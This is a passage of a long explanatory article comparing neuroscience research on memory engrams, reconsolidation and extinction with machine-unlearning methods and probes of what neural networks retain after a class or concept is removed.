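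*AI Engram* acknowledges that it identifies a part of the finished network that can be separated by its function, and does not reconstruct the change that learning made. It keeps the word "engram" because the part meets the four criteria. For neuroscientists, however, an engram is a lasting change produced by an experience. The protein in Hayashi-Takagi's experiment was at least aimed at such a change, since it marked synapses that had recently grown, but the formula uses no information about when or how any weight acquired its value.

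The reported experiments also do not test all four criteria equally. Subtracting a trace tests necessity, and checking the remaining classes tests specificity. The paper also reports adding and subtracting traces for features such as glasses in a network that reproduces pictures of faces, which shows that traces can strengthen a feature as well as remove it. It defines sufficiency with the example of an untrained network that acquires the knowledge when the trace is added, but it does not report this experiment.

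Meeting all four criteria would still not show that a memory had been erased. In the two-item network, the trace (1, −0.75) meets them all. Placed alone in an empty network, it gives the right output for item 1 and no output for item 2. Subtracting it from the trained network removes the output for item 1 and leaves the output for item 2 unchanged. But the remaining weights, (0, 1.25), differ from those of a network that never learned item 1.

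The necessity test has the same limitation in animals. The neurons that Zhou and colleagues quietened were necessary for normal recall while the drug acted, but the memory returned when the drug wore off. The criteria help identify something a memory depends on, but a temporary block can satisfy them as well as permanent destruction can.

A stronger check would be to train the edited model briefly on some of the removed material and see whether it relearns the rest faster than a model that had never learned any of it. *AI Engram* doesn't report such a test in the main paper or the appendices. Its measures of internal activity go further than checking answers, but they don't show how easily the knowledge could return.

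## Reconsolidation: when recalling a memory makes it changeable

A recalled memory seems to become changeable for some hours and then stabilise again, a process called reconsolidation. Abdou and colleagues relied on it when they used drugs to remove a mouse's fear of one tone, so they had to play the mouse that tone first. If reconsolidation works as its proponents describe, an experimenter can target a memory by reminding the animal of it, without knowing which synapses carry it.

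The idea that recalling a memory makes it changeable contradicted a century of theory. For a few hours after a memory forms, an electric current through the brain, or a drug that stops cells from making proteins, can prevent it from lasting. Neuroscientists call the process that stabilizes a new memory consolidation, and most thought it happened only once. *Memory traces unbound* (Nader, 2003) describes the older view that a consolidated memory was fixed in the brain's physical structure.

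### The control group without a reminder

The American psychologist Donald Lewis and colleagues challenged this view in 1968. They taught rats to fear a burst of noise by following it with a shock to the feet. According to *Memory reconsolidation in aversive and appetitive settings*, a 2013 review, passing a current through the rats' brains a day later affected this fear only if the rats had just heard the noise again. Other researchers found similar effects in several species, including a garden slug, but some attempts failed, and neuroscientists mostly forgot about the work.

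Karim Nader, Glenn Schafe and Joseph LeDoux revived the idea in 2000. Their rats learned that a tone came before a shock. One or 14 days later, the researchers played the tone without the shock and injected anisomycin, a drug that blocks protein production, into part of the amygdala. Other rats received the drug without hearing the tone, or six hours after hearing it.

| What the rats received | Fear of the tone in later tests |
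|---|---|
| The tone, then the drug shortly afterwards | Normal after 4 hours, much weaker after 24 hours |
| The drug without the tone | Normal |
| The tone, then the drug six hours later | Normal |

The most important control is the group that received the drug without a reminder. These rats stayed as afraid as before, so the drug had not left the amygdala unable to produce fear, and it did not erase a memory just by reaching the cells that held it. The reminded rats still showed fear in the test after four hours and lost it only later, as one would expect if the drug had stopped the memory from stabilizing again.

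Nader requires this control and counts an effect as reconsolidation only if the treatment works after recall and fails without it. But meeting this condition does not establish what happened to the memory. Pascale Gisquet-Verrier and David Riccio have argued that a recalled memory incorporates the animal's internal state, including the effects of a drug, and becomes harder to retrieve once that state has passed. Their account also predicts no memory loss in rats that were not reminded.

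### From recall to a stable memory

The standard account has four steps:

1. A reminder activates the memory.
2. Synapses that carry the memory become unstable as cells break down some of their existing proteins.
3. The cells make new proteins.
4. The new proteins stabilise the synapses, apparently within about six hours.

Experiments that prevent a recalled memory from becoming unstable provide good evidence that instability is a separate step. NMDA receptors are proteins on neurons that help start changes in synapses. *Activity Dependent Protein Degradation Is Critical for the Formation and Stability of Fear Memory in the Amygdala*, a 2011 paper, explains that anisomycin no longer disrupts a recalled memory if researchers block these receptors. Blocking them would be less likely to protect the memory if anisomycin simply harmed recently active cells. The paper concludes that protein breakdown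 controls the unstable step.

Other work suggests that reconsolidation uses the same machinery that stores new memories. CREB, the protein that Josselyn's laboratory used to influence which neurons would store a fear memory, also switches on genes that neurons need for lasting memory. When researchers impaired CREB in the mouse forebrain after recall, the mice passed a memory test soon afterwards but failed a later one.

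Reconsolidation is faster than the original consolidation. Nader takes this to mean that recall leaves the structural changes made during learning in place. The connections need new proteins to become stable again, but this should take less time than building them did.

Recall can also make an old memory depend on the hippocampus again. In an experiment that Nader describes, Jacek Dębiec and colleagues taught rats to fear a box and waited 45 days. Destroying the hippocampus then left the fear intact, as the theory of complementary learning systems predicts for an old memory. But if the rats had just spent 90 seconds back in the box, the same operation removed the memory. The hippocampus remained necessary for about two days after the reminder.

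### One of two fears in the same amygdala

In 2007 Valérie Doyère, LeDoux and colleagues tested whether recalling a memory makes only that memory changeable or also others stored nearby. They trained rats to fear two different sounds, each followed by the same shock in separate trials. Then they played one of the sounds and injected anisomycin into the lateral amygdala. The rats became less afraid of that sound but remained afraid of the other.

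Electrodes in the amygdala recorded a matching pattern, in which recall strengthened the response to the recalled sound and a weaker response accompanied the loss of fear. Díaz-Mataix, Dębiec and colleagues (2011), in *Sensory-Specific Associations Stored in the Lateral Amygdala*, extended this work by using the shock itself as the reminder. Dębiec, Díaz-Mataix and colleagues (2010), in *The Amygdala Encodes Specific Sensory Features of an Aversive Reinforcer*, had found that a shock made fears changeable only if the rats had learned them with that kind of shock.

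In Doyère's experiment, the drug reached both memories, so recall must have determined which one it weakened. This is good evidence that two memories in the same small region can be weakened one at a time. It is weaker evidence about memories that share synapses, because the two sounds, like Abdou's two tones, may have reached the amygdala through different synapses. Monfils, Debiec and colleagues note that the amygdala receives sound signals from both the thalamus and the cortex.

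A later paper from LeDoux's laboratory, *The selectivity of aversive memory reconsolidation and extinction processes* (2013), reported a case without this selectivity. Rats heard a tone and saw a light together, followed by a shock, four times. The next day the researchers showed them only the light and injected anisomycin into the amygdala. A day later the rats were much less afraid of the tone, although they had not heard it again before the injection. Without the light as a reminder, the drug did not affect fear of the tone.

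Other rats learned about the tone and the light in separate trials during a single session. Showing these rats the light and giving them the drug left their fear of the tone intact. Each group had only five to eight rats, but an experiment without drugs gave the same pattern. After seeing the light 28 times without a shock, rats that had learned the two cues together lost their fear of both, while rats that had learned them separately lost much more of their fear of the light than of the tone.

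A simple network with one input for the tone and one for the light does not reproduce the shared loss. If both weights start at zero and the network learns by the delta rule that the pair predicts a shock, each weight settles at 0.5. Setting the light's weight to zero leaves the tone's at 0.5, so the network still responds to the tone as much as before. LeDoux and colleagues suggest that the rats either stored the pair as a single combination or stored two linked parts that they recalled together.

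In both cases, which memories became changeable depended on what the rats had learned as one event, not only on where the memories were. Whether two fears in the same region could be changed separately depended on the training.

Reconsolidation mainly concerns how stable a memory is over time, so none of these results shows how widely the brain spreads a memory. A memory held in ten synapses could become unstable on recall just as one held in a million could.

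### When a reminder does not work

Many reminders leave a memory as stable as before. Whether a memory becomes changeable depends on boundary conditions, which include its age, its strength, and whether the reminder contains something unexpected.

The evidence on whether older memories are harder to disrupt is inconsistent. Maria Milekic and Cristina Alberini reported in 2002 that blocking protein production after recall disrupted rats' week-old memories of a place where they had been shocked, but not two-week-old memories. Nader, Schafe and LeDoux, however, found that fear of a tone was still vulnerable after 14 days. The two teams used different tasks and gave the drug in different ways. Several laboratories have also found that strong memories are more resistant than weaker ones.

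The surprise, or prediction error, is the difference between what the animal expects and what happens. In 2013, Díaz-Mataix and colleagues found that repeating the tone and shock exactly as before did not make the memory vulnerable, but delivering the shock at an unexpected moment did. This would make sense if the purpose of reconsolidation is to update memories, since a memory that matches what happened needs no updating. More recently, *The clinically relevant MEK inhibitor mirdametinib combined with D-cycloserine and prediction error* reported that combining two drugs with a surprising reminder weakened fear memories in animal models of post-traumatic stress disorder.

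Too much surprise leads instead to extinction, in which an animal repeatedly hears the tone without the shock and learns that the tone is no longer dangerous. The usual view is that extinction adds a second memory that competes with the first, which would explain why the old fear often returns. However, *Memory engram stability and flexibility*, a 2024 review, also describes studies in which extinction reversed the synaptic changes that the original learning had produced. The review describes the question as unresolved.

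Extinction and reconsolidation can both begin with a tone without a shock, and both seem to need new proteins. A drug that blocks protein synthesis, given after such a tone, should therefore make the animal less afraid if it blocks reconsolidation, but keep it afraid for longer if it blocks extinction. Nader cites two studies in which anisomycin blocked extinction, and in both the reminder had already caused considerable extinction. He proposed that the two processes compete and that the drug mostly affects whichever is dominant.

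This proposal does not fit all the evidence. LeDoux, Duvarci and Nader reported in *Intra-amygdala anisomycin blocks the reconsolidation of briefly reactivated or extinguished auditory fear memories* that anisomycin weakened fear both after a brief reminder and after extinction. *Memory retrieval, reconsolidation, and extinction*, a 2023 review, suggests that extinction depends partly on other circuits, including input from the prefrontal cortex, so a drug in the amygdala might spare extinction. *How Fear Memory is Updated* (2025) lists several competing accounts, including one in which a stable period separates reconsolidation from extinction.

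### Attempts to weaken fear in people

Anisomycin is too toxic to give to people at the doses that cause memory loss in rats. In *Beyond extinction*, Kindt, Soeter and Vervliet (2009) instead used propranolol, a common heart drug that blocks some effects of noradrenaline and may reduce protein production indirectly. Volunteers learned to fear a cue and later took the drug before seeing the cue again. The next day, the cue no longer made them startle more strongly at a loud noise, and the fear did not return when the researchers tried to revive it.

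*New avenues for treating emotional memory disorders*, a review from Kindt's group, says that the treatment removed the emotional part of the memory and left factual recollection unchanged. The volunteers could still report that the cue had come before a shock, so "erased" here refers only to the emotional part. This fits the view that different regions hold different components of a memory.

In 2009 Marie Monfils and colleagues described a method that needs no drug. They gave rats a single reminder and then, while the memory was supposedly unstable, began extinction training. They hoped the new information would change the old memory instead of forming a separate one. Schiller, Monfils and colleagues applied the method to people in *Preventing the return of fear in humans using reconsolidation update mechanisms* (2010). Volunteers saw blue and yellow squares, and one colour came with a mild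 shock to the wrist on 37.5% of trials. The next day, some saw that colour once, ten minutes before extinction training. Others saw it six hours before, or had no reminder. A day later, fear, measured by skin sweating, had returned in every group except the ten-minute one. The difference still seemed to hold among those tested a year later.

### The replication dispute

Tom Beckers and colleagues at KU Leuven in Belgium tried to repeat the main part of Schiller's experiment. A journal had agreed in advance to publish the results, whatever they were. McIntosh and Chambers (2020), in *The three R's of scientific integrity*, report that about three quarters of the first 35 participants failed the published inclusion criteria. The original paper had reported excluding only 8%.

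When the replicators asked for the original data, Schiller disclosed that about half of all participants had been left out, many because of judgement calls made during the study. The original team later published a correction. The team also supplied exclusion criteria that approximately matched its decisions, and the replicators adopted them.

Chalkia, Schroyens and colleagues (2020), in *No persistent attenuation of fear memories in humans*, reported that the reminder gave no advantage over ordinary extinction training. Of the 246 people they tested, 124 met the criteria, and those 124 were almost three times as many as in the matching groups of the original experiment.

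Chalkia, Van Oudenhove and Beckers (2020) separately reanalysed Schiller's data using several sets of exclusion rules. The results resembled the published pattern only under the original judgement calls about which participants to exclude, and even then a crucial difference between the groups was not statistically significant. McIntosh and Chambers conclude that the 2010 study should no longer count as evidence for the effect in humans, but they do not extend this criticism to other studies.

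Those other studies had mixed results. *Are fear memories erasable* (Golkar, Bellander and colleagues, 2012) found no benefit from a reminder in two experiments, while several other groups reported success with modified procedures. A 2016 meta-analysis by Kredlow and colleagues found a small to moderate benefit for fear memories in humans. In animals, it found no significant benefit for fear memories, but the method worked better for memories of rewards. *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning*, published in July 2026, concludes that only a minority of later studies reproduced Schiller's result.

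The drug experiments have had similar problems. *Acute but Not Permanent Effects of Propranolol on Fear Memory Expression* reported that propranolol reduced fear in people only temporarily. In *Lack of drug-induced post-retrieval amnesia for auditory fear memories in rats*, Luyten, Schnell and colleagues (2021) gave rats propranolol, anisomycin or one of two other drugs after recall. Their seven experiments included an exact repeat of an earlier success, and none produced a loss of memory. Together, the results were about ten times more probable if the drugs had no such effect than if they did.

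This result does not directly contradict the 2000 experiment, because Luyten and colleagues injected the drugs into the body, not the amygdala. Nader had argued in 2003 that a drug given this way might reach the brain too late, since reconsolidation is fast. The drugs Luyten's team used did have other effects, such as slowing weight gain. But when the team gave one of them immediately after training, a standard way to prevent a new memory from lasting, the rats became more afraid instead of less. The drug therefore failed to block ordinary consolidation too, which makes its failure to block reconsolidation harder to interpret.

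The earlier literature may also make the effect look more reliable than it is. Luyten and colleagues knew of almost no published failures with this kind of fear in rodents, even though their own attempts failed repeatedly. *Reactivation-Dependent Amnesia for Contextual Fear Memories* (Schroyens, Sigwald and colleagues, 2020) found evidence of publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often, in studies of fear of places.

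Defenders of reconsolidation reply that a failed experiment may not have made the memory unstable, since small differences in the reminder could matter. *The surprising subtleties of changing fear memory* (2018) acknowledges that researchers can neither observe this process in the human brain nor target it locally. The reply is plausible, but it could excuse almost any failure unless researchers specify the necessary conditions beforehand. Chalkia and colleagues add that searching for those conditions makes sense only after an exact replication has shown that the effect exists.

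Recent results have not settled the dispute. Peters, Filmer and colleagues (2025), in *Re-encountering the phobic cue within days after a reconsolidation intervention is crucial*, treated 69 people with spider phobia. Each spent a few minutes close to a tarantula and then took either propranolol or a placebo. At first the two treatments worked equally well. Over the following year, those who had taken propranolol were less afraid than the placebo group, but only if they had met spiders again two days after treatment rather than four weeks after.

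If the drug had simply erased the fear, the later meeting should have mattered much less. Peters and colleagues conclude that patients may need to experience the change in their own behaviour for it to last. *Mapping memory at scale*, a July 2026 review, describes the results of randomised propranolol trials for post-traumatic stress disorder as mixed.

*Dissociable memory modulation mechanisms facilitate fear amnesia at different timescales* (2025) reports that a reminder before extinction can reduce fear in people both soon afterwards and a day later. Because reconsolidation takes hours, another process would have to cause the early effect, and perhaps part of the later one. Animal studies also continue to report positive results. *Ayahuasca Impairs Fear Memory Reconsolidation and Promotes Rapid Structural Plasticity* (2026) reports that ayahuasca, a psychoactive brew, reduced rodents'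 later freezing whether given 20 minutes before recall or three hours after.

The strongest evidence for reconsolidation comes from animal experiments in which researchers delivered drugs directly to the relevant brain region and included a control group that had no reminder. The evidence that a pill or a well-timed reminder can permanently weaken a human memory is much less reliable.

### Old memory or new one

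Samuel Gershman and colleagues proposed in 2017 that an animal's interpretation of events determines whether an old memory changes. In their model, the animal infers the hidden, or latent, causes of what it observes. When a tone that used to come with a shock now comes without one, the animal revises the old memory if it infers the same cause as before. If it infers a new cause, it forms a new memory and leaves the old one mostly unchanged.

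A simplified version shows how the timing of a reminder could matter. Let r be the initial odds that the old cause is still at work rather than a new one. The old cause predicts a shock of size δ, and the new one predicts no shock. After n tones without a shock, the odds become:

$$\text{odds} = r\,q^{\,n\delta^2}$$

Here a full-sized surprise (δ = 1) multiplies the odds by q. If r = 4 and q = 0.3, four silent tones in quick succession, while the animal still fully expects a shock, lower the chance that the old cause is at work from 80% to about 3%. The animal mostly attributes the silence to a new cause, so the old memory survives.

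Now suppose the animal hears one silent tone, which lowers the chance to about 55%, and then has a pause. In the model, the animal keeps revising its expectations during the pause. If δ falls to 0.5, each further silent tone is much less surprising, and three more lower the chance only to about 33%. The animal still partly attributes the later tones to the old cause, so they continue to weaken the old memory. This is how the model explains the apparent benefit of a reminder ten minutes before extinction.

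The same reasoning covers several boundary conditions. A long delay since training protects old memories by lowering r, and a strong expectation of a shock protects strong memories by increasing δ. But the model was partly designed to explain the benefit of a reminder before extinction, and the best human evidence for that benefit has since failed to replicate. The idea is still influential. For example, the response to reviewers for *Dissociable memory modulation mechanisms* defends the study's protocol by suggesting that the spacing of the first two tones might affect which cause people infer.

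A 2011 model by Remus Osan, Adriano Tort and Olavo Amaral is a network like Hopfield's in which two separate processes change the connection weights. One strengthens connections between units that are active together. The other weakens the connections responsible for a mismatch between the recalled memory and the present situation. The simulated drug blocks mainly the strengthening.

When the mismatch is small, the memory stays as it was. A moderate mismatch weakens some of the old connections while new ones form, so the drug, which blocks strengthening, damages the memory. A large mismatch produces a separate extinction memory, and the drug stops that memory from forming instead of damaging the original. The model shows that a network with superposed storage can have reconsolidation, but only because its designers added a rule that makes recall change the weights.

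### Recall without a window

Recalling a fact does not make it changeable in an ordinary language model. When the model answers a question, it multiplies activations by weights and leaves the weights unchanged, so asking for the same fact a million times would not make that fact any easier to remove. A few experimental designs do change some weights during use. Titans, which Google researchers introduced at the end of 2024, has a memory module that updates itself as it reads, with larger changes for surprising text. But those changes depend on what it reads, and recalling an old item does not make that item unstable.

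Training includes a step that looks more like recall, because the program runs each example through the network before it changes any weights. The activations from this step affect which weights change. In the delta rule, for instance, a weight whose input is zero stays the same. But if the program stops after this step, the network is exactly as it was, because a weight keeps its value until the program changes it. In Nader's rats, however, blocking the production of new proteins after recall weakened the memory, because the recalled memory needed those proteins to last.

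An engineer can also change any of a model's weights at any time, so its knowledge is never in a stable state that prevents changes. The lack of a reconsolidation window therefore can't explain why trained knowledge is hard to remove. It is hard to remove because the right change is hard to find, and when items overlap, that change can depend on what else the network has learned.

Reconsolidation would help an experimenter with this problem, because the reminder selects which synapses can change. Some unlearning methods use the forget set in a comparable way. SalUn, a 2023 method by Chongyu Fan and colleagues, calculates how strongly each weight affects the model's performance on the forget set, then changes only the most influential weights. When it was used to forget randomly chosen pictures from CIFAR-10, its results were within about 0.2% of those from retraining. But a weight that strongly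 affects the forget set may also matter for the retain set. SalUn has no equivalent of the unstable state that protected the memory of the second sound in Doyère's rats, so it has to limit the damage through its choice of weights and the way it retrains them.

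## Whether a missing memory is gone or only out of reach

Most experiments on reconsolidation measured how much an animal froze. A rat that stops freezing at a tone may have lost the memory, or may still have it but be unable to use it. *Engram neurons*, a review of research on memory cells, distinguishes a memory that is no longer available from one that is not currently accessible.

Testing an animal with a cue can't show whether a missing memory is gone or only out of reach. Suppose the cue activates some memory cells through a connection of strength a, and those cells produce fear through a connection of strength b. The cue then produces fear of size a × b, which is zero whether the memory is out of reach (a = 0) or gone (b = 0). Switching on the memory cells directly would measure b alone.

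### Recall by light

Tomás Ryan, Susumu Tonegawa and colleagues did roughly this in 2015. They shocked mice in a box and used the same light-sensitive labelling as in Tonegawa's earlier test of artificial recall. Immediately after training, they gave some mice anisomycin, the drug that blocks protein production, and others salt water.

| Day after training | Test | Salt water | Anisomycin |
|---|---|---|---|
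| 1 | Training box | Froze | Froze much less |
| 2 | Different box, light off | Did not freeze | Did not freeze |
| 2 | Different box, light on | Froze | Froze about as much as the other group |
| 3 | Training box | Froze | Froze much less |

The test on the third day shows that the mice still had amnesia when the light made them freeze. Light did not cause freezing in mice that had explored the box without a shock, so stimulating these cells is not frightening in itself. Light also caused freezing when the researchers gave the drug after a reminder instead of after training, so in that experiment at least, blocking reconsolidation had not erased the memory.

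In the salt-water group, the labelled cells had stronger synapses and more dendritic spines than their neighbours, but in the anisomycin group they did not. In both groups, though, labelled cells in the dentate gyrus were more likely to connect to labelled cells in CA3, the next region along, than to unlabelled ones. Ryan and colleagues proposed that the pattern of connections stores the memory, while stronger synapses let ordinary cues reach it. *What is memory?* takes the same view.

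There are other explanations for why light can trigger recall of a memory after a drug has stopped natural cues from doing so. *Feedforward inhibition lets protein synthesis inhibitors block natural but spare optogenetic recall*, a 2026 modelling study, attributes the difference to circuits in which an incoming signal also activates cells that quieten its target. Gisquet-Verrier (2022), in *Can Forgetting Be Due to Changes in Engram Cell Plasticity?*, notes that giving an animal the drug again before the test can also bring a memory back. This fits the proposal that the drug's effects become part of the memory, an explanation that does not require any synapses to weaken.

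The block on protein production was also incomplete. The light-sensitive channel is itself a protein the cells had to make, and the mice that received anisomycin made as much of it as the others. Their cells might have made enough other protein to preserve part of the memory.

### A longer block

A Korean group led by Bong-Kiun Kaang tested this by giving the drug for longer. In *Protein Synthesis Blockade Prevents Fear Memory Reactivation*, published in January 2026, Ilgang Hong and colleagues studied the path from the lower part of CA1 to the basal amygdala, using a method that makes synapses glow in different colours depending on which cells they connect. After mice learned to fear a box, synapses between engram cells became more numerous and their spines grew. Synapses between engram cells and other cells rarely changed in this way, according to Asia Business Daily's *IBS Identifies Synaptic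 Strengthening Between Engram Cells as a Key Condition*.

One injection of anisomycin after training reproduced the 2015 result. The mice remembered poorly when they returned to the box but froze when light activated their engram cells. Four injections over six hours abolished both kinds of recall. A single injection shrank the synapses' spines but left the number of synapses about the same, while four injections reduced both.

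Kim, Hong and Kaang (2026), in *Comprehensive protein synthesis inhibition impairs natural and artificial memory recall*, got a similar result by combining anisomycin with a second drug, cycloheximide. Light made the nine untreated mice and the eight given only anisomycin freeze, but not the seven given both drugs. The combined treatment in Abdou's experiment with two tones had also prevented light from reviving a fear. So the success of the 2015 experiment may have depended on how thoroughly the drug worked.

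These results fit the idea that a memory needs its engram-to-engram synapses, but they don't prove it. A reviewer on PREreview, a site where scientists comment on preprints, notes that Hong and colleagues didn't block those synapses directly in the first study. They blocked protein production, which disrupts many other processes in a cell. The reviewer also suggests that four injections might have made the mice restless, which would reduce freezing even if the memory were intact.

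Freezing under the light shows that something from the training survived, but a mouse that doesn't freeze may still have the memory. The light may have reached too few cells or flashed at the wrong rate, as happened in CA1 in an earlier experiment. In both Korean studies, the mice received the drugs straight after training, so at most the drugs prevented a memory from lasting, and removing an established memory could be harder.

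Other work has begun to identify what controls access to memories. The Canadian Association for Neuroscience's *Brain Star Award Winner Sung Mo Park* describes a study by Sungmo Park, Sheena Josselyn and colleagues of mice with a condition like Alzheimer's disease. Engram cells in these mice had lost too many of one type of receptor, a protein that detects signals from other neurons, and ordinary cues no longer produced recall. A molecule that prevents this loss restored recall lastingly, but only if the engram cells were highly active while it acted, for example during an attempt to remember. The team also made memories inaccessible in healthy mice, then restored access in the same way.

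### Sea slugs that relearned too easily

*Aplysia*, a sea slug, pulls in its siphon when something touches it. After a series of shocks to the tail, it holds the siphon in for much longer. This simple form of memory is called sensitisation. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2014), in *Reinstatement of long-term memory following erasure of its behavioral and synaptic expression*, eliminated the longer response and then tested whether the memory was gone too.

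Two days after five bouts of shocks, the slugs withdrew for about 54 seconds, compared with 2.5 seconds in untrained slugs. A reminder followed by anisomycin cut this to 5 seconds, and three further bouts brought it back to 57 seconds. The same three bouts gave untrained slugs no lasting memory, so the trained slugs must have kept some trace of their original training. A drug that blocks an enzyme thought to maintain memories also shortened the withdrawal, without a reminder, and three more bouts again restored it.

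Chen and colleagues also grew pairs of slug neurons in a dish, using pulses of serotonin in place of shocks. Five pulses nearly doubled the number of contacts between the neurons. A reminder pulse and anisomycin returned the number almost to normal but did not restore the original arrangement. The neurons lost 68% of the contacts that had grown after the serotonin and 56% of the original ones, a difference that was not statistically significant, and they also grew others.

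Chen and colleagues concluded that synapses may express this memory without storing it, and suggested that it might be stored in the cell nucleus, as chemical changes that affect which genes are active. They also considered a weaker explanation, in which the drugs destroyed the memory and left only some priming that made it easier to relearn.

One of their own experiments makes the weaker explanation plausible. They gave four untrained slugs three bouts of shocks together with a drug that makes genes easier to switch on. A day later these slugs withdrew for about 60 seconds, compared with 2 seconds in slugs given only the shocks. Three bouts can therefore produce the full effect in a slug with no memory to recover, if its cells are ready to learn. Readiness is especially hard to tell from memory in sensitisation, because the slug learns only to react more strongly and doesn't have to get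 any particular fact right.

The evidence about genes also has another possible explanation. *Memory Synapses Are Defined by Distinct Molecular Complexes* proposes that groups of proteins mark the synapses that hold a memory, and that these groups fall apart unless the cell keeps making their components. If so, interfering with genes would destroy a memory even if it were stored at the synapses.

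Pearce, Cai and colleagues (2017), in *Role of protein synthesis and DNA methylation*, found that partial training could establish the memory if they had started blocking protein production with the drug shortly after the original training, but not if they had blocked it during training. As in the Korean mice, whether anything survived depended on when and how thoroughly the researchers intervened.

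### Fear that returns after extinction

Extinction provides evidence of hidden memories without drugs or light. The old fear often returns a few weeks after extinction training, and it can also return when the animal hears the tone in a different box or after a single shock without the tone. In none of these cases does the animal learn again that the tone predicts a shock, so the original learning must have left something behind. The single-shock test requires a comparison with animals that never learned to fear the tone, since a shock could make any animal more fearful.

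A small network shows how extinction can hide a response without removing it. The network has one input for the tone and another for the box, and its weights start at (1, 0), so the tone alone produces an output of 1. Training with the delta rule then teaches the network to output 0 when the tone sounds in this box. Both inputs are active during training, so the rule lowers both weights equally until they settle at (0.5, −0.5). The tone then produces an output of 0 in this box but still produces 0.5 in any other box.

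Half of the original response is gone and the other half is only masked, though all of it would seem gone in a test in the training box. How much is lost rather than masked depends on which inputs are active during extinction.

In animals, the extinction memory that masks the old fear can itself be weakened. *Enhancement of extinction memory by pharmacological and behavioral interventions* reports that when rats briefly recalled their extinction training, this memory needed new proteins to persist.

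### Everyday forgetting

Ryan's laboratory later asked whether ordinary forgetting, without drugs or extinction, also leaves the memory in place. In *Natural forgetting reversibly modulates engram expression* (2024), O'Leary, Bruckner and colleagues tested this in mice, which spend longer exploring unfamiliar objects than familiar ones. A day after seeing a pair of objects, the mice preferred a new object to one they had seen. After two weeks they explored both equally, as if they had forgotten.

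The mice that forgot had as many labelled engram cells in the dentate gyrus as mice tested after a day, but fewer of these cells became active during the test. Their labelled cells also had fewer and smaller spines. When the researchers activated the labelled cells with light for three minutes just before the two-week test, the mice again preferred the new object.

This last result is encouraging but not strong. It compares eight mice with eleven, and the confidence interval for the difference between the groups only just excludes zero. The comparison mice received no light, so it is also possible that stimulation affects curiosity in general.

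A reminder had a clearer effect. Mice that spent five minutes with the original objects an hour before the test recognised them, and more of their original engram cells became active. Five minutes was too short for untrained mice to learn the objects, even when the test came an hour later. However, the reminder group had only five mice. *Transcriptional Analysis of Savings Memory Suggests Forgetting is Due to Retrieval Failure* describes a similar approach in *Aplysia*, using a reminder too weak to give an untrained slug a long-term memory.

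Ryan told Yuhas, in *Forgotten Memories May Remain Intact in the Brain*, about a related experiment on interference. Mice saw objects in one location and then identical objects in another, which made them forget the first location. Activating the engram cells with light revived the memory. Blocking those cells during the second experience prevented the forgetting, so they had to be active for the mice to forget. Ryan sees this forgetting as a form of learning, in which the brain selects which of two competing memories to express.

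Even a fear memory from infancy can survive. *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* reports that adult mice froze when light activated cells that had been labelled during a shock at 17 days old. Mice normally show no lasting memories from that age.

Forgetting can also change the memory trace. An, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Contamination of Engram Coactivity Networks During Forgetting*, let mice explore something new soon after they learned where an object was. If the mice did so while the memory still depended on making new proteins, they forgot the location, and the cells active during the test no longer fired together in the same combinations. Once the memory had stabilised, the new experience affected only the edges of this network of cells. A forgotten memory may therefore be intact, altered or destroyed, and a behavioural test on its own cannot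 show which.

### Reading the weights of a small network

Researchers can look for leftover knowledge in an artificial network without training it further, but knowing what to look for is difficult. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* by using two-layer networks so small that a person can read what the weights encode.

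Each network learned a logical rule. In a typical case there were 16 inputs, each true or false, divided into four groups of four called clauses. Each clause stood for one concept, and the network had to output "yes" if every input in at least one clause was true. After training, some units detected a particular clause through large positive weights from its inputs, while others suppressed false alarms.

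Kodama and colleagues then used three methods to remove a clause from the network. Gradient ascent runs training backwards, making the network worse at the chosen examples. The task-vector method trains a copy of the network to be better at the clause, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original. Distillation trains a new network, starting from random weights, to imitate the old one using only material on the other clauses. They adjusted each method until the network no longer detected the chosen clause but still detected the rest.

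They used cosine distance to compare the clause's weights before and after. This distance is 0 when two lists of weights point in the same direction and 1 when they are unrelated.

| Method | Distance in units that detect clauses | Distance in units that suppress false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| Task vector | 0.004 | 0.017 |
| Distillation | 1.013 | 0.989 |

Gradient ascent and task vectors had hardly changed the way the network encoded the clause, but a unit can stop detecting a clause even when its weights keep the same direction. Suppose a unit has a weight of 1 from each of its four inputs and responds when the total exceeds 3.5. It detects the clause because four true inputs add up to 4. If each weight falls to 0.85, the total is at most 3.4 and the unit never responds, yet the cosine distance between the old and new weights is 0.

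The figures for distillation are harder to interpret because a network that starts from different random weights will usually assign clauses to different units. The distance could be near 1 even if the new network had learned the clause perfectly. The relearning tests in the same study are better evidence. Training on the other clauses often revived the missing one after gradient ascent or a task vector but never after distillation, at least when the clauses had no inputs in common.

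### What a probe finds in an unlearned classifier

Nobody can read a larger network in this way, so researchers use probes. An image classifier has many layers that turn a picture into a list of features, and a last layer that turns the features into a class such as "aeroplane". A linear probe is a new last layer that researchers train on the features while keeping the earlier layers fixed. If the probe can recognise the removed class, the features still distinguish it from other classes.

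Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, applied this test to several common unlearning methods. The table follows two of them. Random labelling trains the network to give arbitrary answers for the removed class. SCRUB trains it to disagree with the original network on that class and agree with it on the others. After either method, the networks in the table named the removed classes correctly at most 5.5% of the time. The probes did far better:

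| Network | Probe's accuracy after removing 1 of 10 classes | After removing 1 of 100 | After removing 20 of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, nothing removed | 94.0% | 75.0% | 66.1% |
| Random labelling | 92.5% | 79.0% | 57.8% |
| SCRUB | 74.8% | 72.4% | 56.9% |
| Retrained without the removed classes | 77.4% | 85.2% | 30.4% |

The retrained network in the last row had never been shown an aeroplane, yet a probe using its features recognised 77% of aeroplanes, because features learned from birds, ships and lorries are useful for aeroplanes too. The probe is also trained on labelled pictures of the removed class, so it learns about the class afresh. Probe accuracy therefore shows that a network remembers the removed class only to the extent that it exceeds the retrained network's accuracy.

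By that measure, the evidence is mixed. With one class in ten removed, random labelling left an excess of 15 percentage points over the retrained network, and SCRUB left none. With one class in a hundred removed, neither method left any. With 20 classes in 200 removed, both left an excess of more than 26 points, which is good evidence that the network retained much of what it had learned about those classes.

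Gao and colleagues also explain how the output can fail while the features survive. In a thoroughly trained classifier, pictures of one class produce nearly the same features, which cluster around an average μ, and the last layer's weights for that class point in the same direction as μ. The network picks the class whose weights match the features best. If gradient ascent is free to change only the last layer, the best solution for a removed class k is:

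$$w_k = -(1-\gamma)\,\mu_k$$

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. The weights for the removed class now point directly away from its pictures, so the network never chooses that class, although the features are unchanged.

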